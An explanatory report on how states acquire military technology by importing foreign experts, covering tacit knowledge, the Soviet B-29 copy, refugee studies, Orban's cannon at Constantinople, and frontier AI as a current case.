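# How states without leading producers acquire advanced military technology through imported expertise

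## What it means to import expertise

A state imports expertise when it brings in people who know how to make something that its own people cannot. These experts may be foreigners, or nationals who learned the work in another country's industry. They work for the state that brought them in, called the host state, and teach its people. As early as the fifteenth century, European rulers competed for men who could cast cannon. The newly independent United States drew machinists from Britain in breach of British emigration law, and later governments sought rocket engineers, aircraft designers and chip specialists. These people usually came from a leading producer, meaning a state or firm that can design and make the most advanced version of a technology at a given time.

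The political scientist Peter Andreas, quoted in Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary's Path to AI Sovereignty*, explains the basic reason for importing experts. Smuggled British machinery was useless to Americans who could not run it, so "the machinist was more valuable than the machine", and a good machinist could also improve the design. Hiring experts is only one way to acquire foreign technology, and most states have combined several.

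### The other routes, and what they leave out

Desouza (2017), in *Transfer of Defence Technology*, a study of India's options, separates know-how from know-why, which helps to tell the routes apart. Know-how is the knowledge needed to make a product to an existing design. Know-why is an understanding of why a part has a certain dimension or composition, which an engineer must have to change the design or start a new one.

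Buying finished weapons is the quickest way to acquire advanced military technology. The buyer learns to operate the weapon and do some of the maintenance, and Desouza suggests that stocking a lifetime's supply of spare parts can be cheaper than learning to make them. But the buyer cannot build a replacement, and the seller can refuse the next order. *The Role of Intangible Transfer* (2022), a paper on export controls, ties real autonomy to knowing how to produce basic parts and, above all, how to design complex systems.

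Under licensed production, the seller permits local manufacture and supplies drawings, special machinery and training. In India, foreign firms first delivered complete weapons, then partly assembled kits, then kits of loose parts, so local workers gradually took on more of the assembly. Later contracts let Indian factories make many of the parts as well. The sellers still shipped certain critical parts ready-made, and Desouza finds that they never supplied the know-why. India tried to buy it by asking foreign arms suppliers to transfer critical technologies as part of their contracts. A senior Indian official told him that India received eight proposals, at prices around a hundred times those of manufacturing technology, and accepted none.

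A licence usually also limits how much the licensee may produce and for how long. Small Arms Survey's *Multiplying the Sources* (2007) describes a Venezuelan licence for Russian AK-103 rifles that ran for ten years and capped output at 25,000 rifles a year. The licensee still depends on foreign technology and goodwill, but it keeps what its workers have learned even if relations sour.

The line between a licence and imported expertise is blurry in practice. *Technology Transfer and Risks of Knowledge Leakages Through Training Activities* (Coadour, Droff and Bellais, 2019) found that exporters now add training to their contracts because customers want to master the technology, and that the trainers disagree about how much knowledge leaks as a result. Joint ventures blur the line further. When Turkey began building American F-16 fighters in the 1980s, Lockheed Martin supplied the joint company's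 general manager for 14 years and three experienced directors for five. The company built 308 aircraft, and after twenty years the Turkish government bought out its American partners. Lockheed Martin's managers taught Turkish staff much as hired experts would have, but they came from a firm with its own technology to protect.

A state can copy a captured weapon without a seller. Engineers take the weapon apart, measure it and try to reproduce it. They learn its shape and materials, but have to guess how it was manufactured and which tolerances matter. Desouza holds that copying yields neither know-how nor know-why, and that the growing share of software in modern weapons makes it nearly impossible. That claim is too strong for simple weapons. Small Arms Survey estimated that, among producers who had acquired their technology from others, only 57 per cent of the small arms they made were produced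 under licence. However, rifles are a mature technology, and a disproportionate share of the unlicensed output used Soviet designs. The Soviet Union had granted licences to countries in its zones of influence, so some of these factories may well have started with Soviet help rather than a captured rifle.

Espionage delivers codified knowledge, meaning knowledge recorded in documents, drawings, code or data. CIPS's *Intellectual Property, Industrial Espionage and the Future of Military Diffusion* predicts that thieves will rely less on taking apart whole weapons and more on cyber-attacks against the states and companies that hold the designs. Desouza points out that machines do not transfer a technology by themselves, because critical know-how stays with the engineers. Stolen files have the same weakness as a legally purchased factory, and the thief also cannot ask the designer what a drawing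 means.

Sending students abroad is slower and produces people who understand the science. Americans went to Germany in the late nineteenth century, Japanese scholars to British universities, and large numbers of Chinese students to foreign universities after 1978. Students seldom learn how to manufacture a current weapon while earning a degree. Graduates count as imported expertise if they work for a foreign firm before returning home. Those who return straight after their studies are better described as locals who can learn faster from imported experts.

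Alliance aid can include any of these routes, at a price that a friendly government sets for political reasons. Small Arms Survey reports that the Soviet Union granted its licences mainly to gain political influence. The recipient may get weapons, factories and advisers that it could not otherwise have afforded, but the patron decides what the advisers teach and when they leave.

Hiring experts directly gives the host state more say over the task. Around 2002 the Chinese carmaker Chery engaged an Austrian engineering specialist to transfer engine design technology and the know-how to build an engine. Its new plant opened in 2005 with plans for 150,000 engines, at a cost of $370 million. This was a civilian project, but the deal covered design, which arms licences leave out. Desouza still sees obstacles to hiring experts. An expert who teaches everything destroys his own market value, so he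 will probably hold something back. His home government may require an export permit, since under international rules even a briefing to a foreign visitor counts as a transfer of technology. One expert may also not be enough for work that a network of scientists now does together.

### Four levels of success

People can mean very different things when they call an effort to import expertise a success. The scale below is original to this report. It uses an invented example in which a small kingdom with no gun industry hires a foreign gun-founder.

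1. One working system. The founder casts a single bronze gun, and the king uses it to batter down a rebel castle. The founder dies of fever that winter, and nobody else in the kingdom can cast another.
2. Repeated production by local staff. The founder lives and trains six apprentices. After he goes home they cast a dozen guns a year to his pattern. They do not know why the breech has to be so thick, and they do not dare to change it.
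3. Independent design. The apprentices come to understand how the metal contains the force of the powder. When the king asks for a gun light enough to go on a ship, they design one that works, though the best foreign guns shoot farther.
4. Keeping pace with the leading producer. Foreign founders learn to make good guns from cheaper cast iron. The royal foundry has its own iron guns within a few years, and it catches up again after the next change, and the one after that.

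Licensed production can bring a state to the point of repeated production, but progress tends to stop there because the seller keeps the knowledge of why the design works. Keeping pace with the leading producers is harder than designing independently, because their technology keeps advancing. Desouza's earlier article, *Transfer of Defence Technology to India* (2016), describes how India's own arms production rose in volume and technical level over the decades while technology elsewhere advanced faster. Not every state needs to reach the top of the scale, since older weapons are enough against neighbours with outdated defences.

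### The conditions, and the trouble with famous cases

Seven conditions might explain how far the kingdom gets. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice and contact that its holder cannot fully write down, such as the founder's eye for when the bronze is ready to pour. Complementary inputs are the copper, tin, fuel, furnaces, money and labour without which his skill produces nothing. Absorptive capacity is the ability of local people and organisations to understand, apply and extend what he brings. Management is the king's ability to tell a real founder from a boaster, give him a sensible task, and keep him long enough to teach. Freedom of movement depends on the founder's home ruler, who may forbid him to leave. Complexity is how many different skills and parts have to work together; a master and a few helpers can cast a gun but not build a jet fighter. Adoption capacity is the army's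 ability to pay for guns and reorganise itself to use them.

Historical cases can test these conditions, but the surviving cases are a skewed sample. Chroniclers recorded dramatic successes and failures, such as a gun that breached a famous wall or a swindler who wasted a treasury. A gun founder who cast a few mediocre pieces and went home may appear only in one line of a payroll, and a secret recruitment that went well may have left no record. Modern records are not much better. Desouza thinks it very likely that Indian government bodies had already tried many of the routes he proposes, yet he found no reported successes and no published reasons for failure. Sellers also like to talk about ventures that went well. Desouza's account of the Turkish F-16s, for example, came from a presentation by Lockheed Martin.

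Nobody knows how many attempts there were, so a success rate calculated from the well-known ones would be worthless. A single case can still show a mechanism at work. If a foundry stopped when the tin ran out, although the founder was still employed, that is evidence that expertise needs complementary inputs, even if many other foundries have been forgotten. One good counterexample can also disprove a claim that something is impossible.

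### Frontier AI as the current case

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are the newest technology to which these conditions might apply. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains them.

An AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is known as compute. An algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding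 correct answers to mathematical problems. The result is a file of weights that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run, much as anyone with powder and shot can fire a gun that somebody else cast. The report estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put hardware at roughly half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff at a quarter to a half. A laboratory that has to buy its own computing cluster would spend far more, since they price 100,000 chips at three to five billion dollars.

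States treat these models as militarily important largely because of what they can do inside computer networks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had an AI system do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty targets, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. By July the strongest American models, tested with their safeguards off, were finishing a different simulated attack, which had 32 steps, six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished it once in ten. These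 were simulations, and the real campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

Defenders want the same tools. In November 2026 OpenAI gave NATO access to its cyber-defence platform, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The praise in that announcement came from the two partners. Asianet Newsable's *NATO Leverages OpenAI Tools to Strengthen Global Cybersecurity Networks* provides firmer evidence, reporting that Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, and that the manufacturer released fixes after researchers had tested the findings. Some governments also want AI for battlefield command. The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026) reports the launch of an Emirati company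 that sells its own defence management systems, amid a national push for independence in AI.

Only the United States and China currently have frontier laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, report that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. Everyone else's access depends on the producers' consent. In June 2026, for example, a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. A state can lead in one technology and still need foreigners for another. This report counts China as a producer of AI models but not of the most advanced chip-making machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML. The United States does not make those machines either.

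Some companies elsewhere dispute the count. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian firm Cohere, adds France and Canada to the list in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the claim, and he also says that Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that the British company Cosine plans to use a British supercomputer to train what it describes as the country's first sovereign frontier model, and to have it ready by the end of 2026. "Frontier" here seems to refer more to independence from foreign suppliers than to a place among the most capable models. The United Arab Emirates has its own Falcon models and, reportedly, about $148 billion of AI investment since early 2024,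 but its chips are American. None of these four countries has a frontier laboratory, but they are much better placed than a state that starts from nothing, since they already have people who can train a large model.

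## Tacit knowledge: what experts carry that documents do not

Documents cannot record everything a gun-founder knows, so a state needs more than a good spy and a good translator to acquire that skill. Japan translated Western technical books on a large scale in the nineteenth century but still had to hire foreign teachers.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in a 2001 article, traces the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a case of imported technology. He had watched a newly imported machine for blowing light bulbs at work in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine ran well in Germany.

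It helps to separate three kinds of tacit knowledge, because a host state has to acquire each of them differently.

Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, use the term somatic tacit knowledge for bodily skills of the hand and eye, such as those needed to build or handle experimental equipment. A welder can pass on this kind of skill by working next to an apprentice, so one good welder may be enough to start a school of welders.

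Experienced designers use their judgement about what will work to decide which plausible design to try first, which measurement to distrust and which fault to ignore. They can often give reasons for a decision afterwards, but memorising those reasons would not teach a beginner to make the next decision well.

Team knowledge is spread across a group, and no single member holds all of it. The engine designer knows how much vibration the airframe can stand, and an inspector knows which supplier's castings crack, so a state that hires one of them gets only part of what the team knows. Collins's term "collective tacit knowledge" sounds similar but is much broader. It refers to knowledge located in a whole society, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of his work.

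### Learning to build a laser

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser as physicists tried to copy it. The laser uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, where an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. Its inventors had to ignore written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. A Canadian defence laboratory ran the first one in early 1968, but the design stayed secret for two years. The laser suited Collins's purpose because it was small and cheap, and its success was easy to judge. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

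In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. They were a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a laser running, or exchanged staff with one. One British laboratory bought a finished laser after an attempt to build one failed. Collins mapped twelve transfers of knowledge between laboratories, and in four of them somebody had moved for a longer period, for instance as a student or visiting fellow.

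After a visit, laboratories often built the laser, failed to make it work, and had to visit or ring again. Their hosts could not have told them everything, because the hosts themselves did not know which features mattered. For example, a source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The successful builders had learned from experience where they could safely be imprecise, which papers tended to leave out. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

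The teacher also had to be someone who had built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never made one, and both failed. A host state should therefore be wary of recruiting the manager who oversaw a weapon programme, or the professor who has read everything about it, instead of the people who did the work.

The scientists in the study also withheld information from each other, which makes the results harder to interpret. They competed for grants and prestige, and some admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So the papers could easily have included some of what they lacked. A later article gave much more detail, including scale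 drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from it still telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work. A host state can hire an expert to obtain either withheld details or unrecorded skills, though it may also be able to steal the details, which it cannot do with the skills.

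Collins also acknowledged that he chose a new experimental technique, which nobody had learned as a student, because it suited his argument. He did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

Eight of the twelve transfers involved no long-term move. The learners were physicists, several with experience of other lasers, and Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. States seldom let rivals visit their weapons laboratories or telephone the designers with questions, so recruitment may be the only contact a rival can get.

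### Could a weapon be forgotten?

Two sociologists at Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, applied Collins's idea to the most closely guarded weapons of all. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that humanity could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Designing and making the weapons requires tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks.
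2. People pass tacit knowledge on by working together, and their own skill decays if they stop practising.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with the knowledge would die without having trained successors.
4. Anybody who then wanted the weapons would have to work out much of the design again, even with the old documents in hand. In that sense the weapons would have been "uninvented".

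The argument depends mainly on whether weapons design needs tacit knowledge, since few people would dispute that skills decay or that designers die. MacKenzie, who reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996), sets out three bodies of evidence that weapons design does need it.

The earliest case is the wartime American project. In 1942 the first plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bomb, provided for 43 people. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned his colleague Edward Teller that the job would be too easy to be worth joining, because only producing the nuclear material was difficult. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had taken for simple practical matters. This is good evidence that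 the published science was not enough, but weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, since engineers can write down many of their solutions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. The designers had a reason to stress how hard they were to replace, because a test ban and tighter budgets threatened their work. But they also described a case in which losing experienced staff seems to have done harm. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left, and the younger ones came to trust their computer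 models. When testing resumed, one experiment showed that the models had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons.

The remaining evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but its copy also took longer than the original and ended up with a significantly different design. These delays fit the idea that a few returning specialists bring home only part of what a team knows. But the Soviet Union would have had to produce its own plutonium in a country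 devastated by war however skilled its designers were, so the four years are a poor measure of how much the missing tacit knowledge delayed it.

Later builders have one advantage over the inventors because they know the weapon can be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this knowledge would encourage a new programme and focus its efforts. They also accept that people could bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and that a state content with a crude weapon might need less skill.

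The laser study gives some idea of how much this advantage is worth. Most British scientists first learned of the Canadians' success from a short note in *New Scientist*. They then knew that an approach many had dismissed was worth their time, but they still could not make the laser work until they had contact with someone who had. Knowing that a task is possible spares a programme doubt and some dead ends, and makes it easier to ask for money, but most of the practical work remains. "Uninvention" would therefore be a matter of degree, and the loss of tacit knowledge is only one part of it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, places this loss alongside the dismantling of the materials and institutions that sustain a weapons programme.

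### The bomber that the Soviet Union copied without its makers

A state that obtained a complex weapon without any of the people who had made it is a harder test of the idea. During the war the Soviet Union asked the United States for 120 B-29 Superfortresses, the most advanced heavy bombers of the time, and got no answer. In July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria landed near Vladivostok. Two more landed later, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it could lawfully intern the aircraft. It eventually let the crews go and kept the bombers. The crews could fly a B-29, but none of the Boeing engineers who had designed it were there to help.

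Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how the Soviet Union copied the B-29. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to complete the copy within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second as a reference and flew a third to gather data and train test crews. They measured, weighed, photographed and described every part and analysed its materials. Draughtsmen turned the results into thousands of drawings, and hundreds of factories began making the parts. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after the order. By 1950 more than 270 were in service.

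Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science museums, recounts that most Western experts dismissed a German newspaper report in November 1946 that the Soviets were copying the B-29, because they thought the Soviet aircraft industry was too backward to do it. At an air show in August 1947, observers saw three of the bombers and hoped they were the American originals the Soviets had interned. A fourth aircraft, a passenger version, showed that the Soviets had built their own, since the Americans had never lost one of that type.

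The Soviet aircraft industry already had relevant experience when it copied the American B-29 as the Tu-4. It had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, and Tupolev was already working on a new one. It had also built American Wright engines under licence for years and developed its own engines from them. One of these was powerful enough to replace the B-29's engine, so the Tu-4's builders did not have to copy the American one. American expertise, acquired through ordinary commercial contracts, had therefore already helped form the Soviet engine industry.

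Other parts of the B-29 were new to Soviet factories, including its plastics and synthetic fabrics, its radar, and above all a system of electrical computers that aimed and fired the guns by remote control. In 1946 the Soviet government even tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes from the United States. Thousands of workers had to learn new trades while working shifts of 12 to 14 hours, seven days a week.

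American sheet aluminium came in thicknesses based on the inch, which Soviet mills could not produce. For each part, engineers had to work out how much strength it needed and then choose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy. They kept its weight within one per cent of the target. A team that had merely traced the parts' outlines could not have done this, so Desouza's claim that copying yields neither know-how nor know-why is wrong, at least for an industry as experienced as this one.

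The Tu-4 also shows that a state can reproduce a complex weapon without help from its makers, which refutes any strong version of the tacit knowledge thesis but not a weaker one. Tupolev's people already had much of the bodily skill, judgement and teamwork that aircraft building requires, and they could learn the rest by practice. They also had the actual bomber, which was much more useful than a description because when a part did not fit or a system failed, they could compare it with one that worked. The bomb designers who worked from Fuchs's documents had no working bomb to examine.

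Stalin's order to copy the bomber down to the smallest detail shows that the engineers did not know which parts they could safely change. The planners feared that changing one part would force changes to others, and they had no Boeing engineer to ask. They were in much the same position as the laboratory staff who struggled to machine perfect electrodes because they had never heard about the banister rail. Tupolev had a more personal reason for caution. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling a design to the Germans, and their chief might have treated any deviation as treason.

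Copying does not seem to have been much quicker than inventing. Boeing had needed about two years to go from its prototype order in August 1940 to the first flight in September 1942, roughly as long as the Soviet copy took. However, the Soviet Union saved the time it would have spent on its own design, which its air force did not expect to have in service until the early 1950s. It also avoided some American mistakes, but the Soviet engine still suffered from fires in its air intake system, much as the American one had.

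With the Tu-4, Soviet industry moved on the four-level scale from one working system to repeated production in about three years. The passenger aircraft at the air show was a first step towards independent design, since Tupolev had joined his own fuselage to the wings and tail of a dismantled B-29. Few host states could have matched this, because most have neither a designer like Tupolev nor the hundreds of factories he could draw on. Weapons have also grown far more complex since the 1940s.

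### How much difference a person makes

Case histories can show that people carry knowledge but not how much, so economists have studied refugees to measure it. Persecution drove skilled people out of their countries for reasons that had little to do with the needs of the places that took them in, so researchers can compare what happened where they arrived with what happened elsewhere. Neither of the two studies below deals with weapons.

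Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scholars in 1933. They compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The comparison suits the question well because Americans could read German chemistry journals in both groups of fields but had newly arrived German chemists to talk to only in the émigrés' fields.

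Émigrés might have found posts in America because their fields were about to grow there anyway. To allow for this, the economists used the fields of dismissed chemists to predict which fields would receive émigrés. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss based on the needs of American industry, so this method removes much of the potential bias, and the estimated increase was still substantial. Most of it came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields, while the inventors already working there did not become more productive. This looks more like the result of teachers attracting students than of émigrés passing secrets to established firms.

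The figure of 31 per cent is an imperfect measure of invention because it is based on patents, which miss inventions that firms keep secret and are a poor guide to quality. The émigrés also brought published science, reputations and contacts, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from those of tacit knowledge. A country without the large chemical companies and good universities of the United States might have gained much less from the same chemists.

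Erik Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, studied an older and poorer host, Brandenburg-Prussia. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew toleration from France's Protestants, the Huguenots, and Brandenburg-Prussia's ruler invited them to settle there. Many were skilled textile workers. Hornung combined lists of Huguenot settlers from 1700 with 1802 records of the inputs and output of Prussian textile manufactories. He found that manufactories in towns where Huguenots had made up a larger share of the population were substantially more productive a century later.

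The Huguenots may have picked towns that were already promising. Hornung dealt with this by using the population losses that towns had suffered in the Thirty Years' War, since the authorities steered settlers towards places with room for them. This works only if those losses had no other lasting effect on the textile trade, which nobody can prove. The Huguenots also brought money and trading connections and received state privileges, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Manufactories that had closed before 1802 also could not appear in that year's records.

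The long delay makes the result less precise but more interesting for a state that wants a lasting industry. The weavers of 1700 were dead by 1802, so if their skill accounts for even part of the difference, they must have taught it to people who taught others in turn.

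## Complementary inputs: what an expert needs from the host state

The Huguenot weavers in Brandenburg-Prussia could not have made cloth without complementary inputs such as looms, wool and the money to buy them. A host state's gain from an expert depends on which of these inputs is scarcest relative to what the work requires.

### The scarcest input

Suppose that in the small kingdom with no gun industry, one founder can oversee four castings a year. Each gun takes two tonnes of bronze, the king can buy four tonnes a year, and his furnaces and labourers can cope with six castings. The kingdom gets two guns, because the bronze runs out after the second. If F is the number of founders, B the tonnes of bronze and W the number of castings the workshop can handle, then:

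guns per year = the smallest of 4F, B/2 and W

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after the economist Wassily Leontief.

| Founders | Bronze (tonnes a year) | Workshop limit | Guns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 6 |

A second founder adds nothing when the king has four or eight tonnes of bronze. With sixteen tonnes, the second founder adds two guns a year, and then the workshop becomes the limit. A founder produces more for a ruler with plenty of metal than for one with little, so the ruler with more metal can afford to pay him more.

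Real production is less rigid. A good founder may spoil fewer castings or manage with a thinner barrel, so his skill can replace some of the bronze, though not all of it. Tupolev's engineers did something similar when they recalculated each part of the B-29 to suit metric aluminium. The number of sellers of the scarce input also matters. The king can look for bronze in a dozen ports, but a state that needs a particular jet engine, or the chips for a frontier AI model, may find only one or two makers.

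### Orban between two rulers

By 1452 the Byzantine Empire had lost nearly all its land, and the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II was preparing to take its capital, Constantinople. A cannon-founder named Orban (or Urban), probably Hungarian, went to work for Mehmed after failing to make a living in the Byzantine emperor's service.

The fullest account of his move is in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* (1975), the English translation of a chronicle by the Byzantine historian Doukas. The founder had come to Constantinople "long ago", although modern accounts often date his offer to the emperor to 1452. The emperor granted him a stipend too small for his skill, and then nobody paid him even that. He grew desperate and left for Mehmed's court, where he received food, clothing and generous pay. Doukas thought a quarter of this pay would have kept him in Constantinople.

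Mehmed asked the founder whether he could cast a gun big enough to break the city's walls. The founder replied that he could, and that he knew the walls exactly, but that he could not promise to fire it. Mehmed told him to cast the gun and leave the firing to him. The founder received a supply of bronze and finished the gun in three months.

Modern retellings often add that the emperor lacked the materials for such a gun. Doukas mentions no shortage of metal, and neither does Laonikos Chalkokondyles, another Byzantine historian, in a passage quoted in Ancient Origins' *Orban*. He writes only that the founder left because he "needed a better salary". The claim is still plausible, because an emperor who could not find a founder's stipend would have struggled to buy many tonnes of bronze. Kritovoulos, a Greek who governed an island for Mehmed and wrote a history of his reign, stresses how much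 the metal and other materials cost. Philippides (2016) describes a city whose wealth had passed to resident Italians and a few very rich citizens, whom later writers accused of withholding it from the defence.

According to Kritovoulos, the sultan's workmen kneaded fine clay with chopped linen and hemp for many days and shaped it into a core forty spans long. They set a hollow outer mould around the core and braced it with iron, wood, earth and stone so that the weight of the metal would not burst it. They built two furnaces beside the mould, loaded them with 1,500 talents of bronze and tin, and heaped charcoal and tree trunks around them. Bellows blew for three days and nights before the metal was ready to pour.

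The Ottomans then had to move the finished gun from Adrianople, now Edirne, to Constantinople. Doukas reports that sixty oxen pulled it on thirty linked wagons while two hundred men on each side steadied it. Fifty carpenters and two hundred assistants went ahead to build bridges over uneven ground, and the journey lasted through February and March 1453. At the siege, the founder soaked the gun in oil after each shot to keep it from cracking. Merchants from Galata, a Genoese settlement across the harbour, supplied oil to the Turks but also fought on the emperor's side.

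No figure for Orban's pay in coin survives, and Doukas may have meant his "quarter" as a reproach to the emperor rather than a calculation. The accounts also disagree about the guns. University of Oxford's *Fall of Constantinople, 1453* gives the largest gun a length of 27 feet and a stone ball of 600 pounds. Ancient Origins' *Orban's Colossal Cannon* gives the same length but a ball of 1,440 to 1,500 pounds. Kritovoulos's forty spans come to about 30 feet if a span is nine inches. Some of the confusion may come from mixing up different guns. Doukas describes one gun that took three months to make, whereas Ancient Origins describes two and says the second, which was twice as large, took three months.

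Kritovoulos also says Mehmed ordered the great gun after the army arrived outside the city in April, while Doukas says he tested it at Adrianople in January. Doukas is more convincing, because a gun cast beside the walls would not have needed sixty oxen to haul it. Doukas also travelled in the region that winter and saw the bodies of a Venetian crew Mehmed had executed. The casting times are easier to reconcile, since the three days in Kritovoulos cover only the melting of the metal.

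### One founder among many

Ottoman artillery was older than the popular story suggests, in which a single foreigner decided the siege and Constantinople might have survived if the emperor had paid him. *Activities in the gun-foundry of the Sultan (Tophâne-i Âmire)* (Bostan, 2004) cites recent research in Turkish archives that dates its beginnings to the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries. Mehmed's father, Murad II, used bombards (large stone-throwing guns) against Constantinople in 1422. Weapons and Warfare's *Ottoman superguns* judges them rather ineffective, and Murad withdrew. The Ottomans therefore had guns before Orban came, but perhaps none that could break the city's walls.

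Mehmed also seems to have had other men who could fire a large gun, since he told Orban to leave the firing to him. But according to Kritovoulos, some of the founders went with their guns to the city wall, so they may have helped to fire them.

Mehmed also had founders other than Orban. Kritovoulos never names Orban, and writes that "cannon-makers" advised the sultan to add one more gun to those he already had. Küre Ansiklopedi, a Turkish online encyclopedia, names Saruca, Müslihiddin and Ali as other masters who cast Mehmed's largest guns. Mehmed brought some seventy guns to the siege, by the University of Oxford's count. If a large gun took three months to make, Orban could have made only a small share of the seventy in the time he had.

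Both chroniclers had reasons to slant the story. Kritovoulos had served Mehmed and may have preferred to credit the sultan's staff as a whole. Doukas, who calls Mehmed a tyrant, may have liked a story in which the Byzantines were punished for their stinginess. But they agree that the sultan supplied the bronze, and neither had an obvious motive to invent that.

A great gun founder could not make up for a lack of transport or supplies. The historian Gabor Agoston explains in *War-Winning Weapons* (2013) that most states could make few large bombards and struggled to haul them over rough ground. Shortages of gunners, shot and powder often made bombardments ineffective, and castles commonly surrendered because they had run out of food, defenders or hope of relief. Even the French bombardment of Castelnuovo in 1494, a standard example of what guns could do, ran short of iron balls.

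Guns mattered at Constantinople. Kritovoulos reports that they brought down much of the outer wall and two towers of the main one, and that Mehmed came to think his tunnels under the walls were a waste of money because the cannon were already breaking the walls down. But the defenders filled the gaps with stakes, brushwood and earth, which absorbed the stone balls without much damage, and they beat back the first assault. Mehmed also had ships dragged overland into the harbour, and Doukas thought that his men outnumbered the defenders by twenty to one. Maria Mavroudi, a historian at Berkeley, said in GunMag Warehouse's *The Guns And Other Arms Of the Siege of Constantinople* that past narratives had overstated the role of the cannon.

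Orban probably gave Mehmed a larger gun than Mehmed's other founders would have made in time for the siege, and close knowledge of the walls. These may have shortened the siege, but Mehmed would still have had dozens of guns and an overwhelming army without him.

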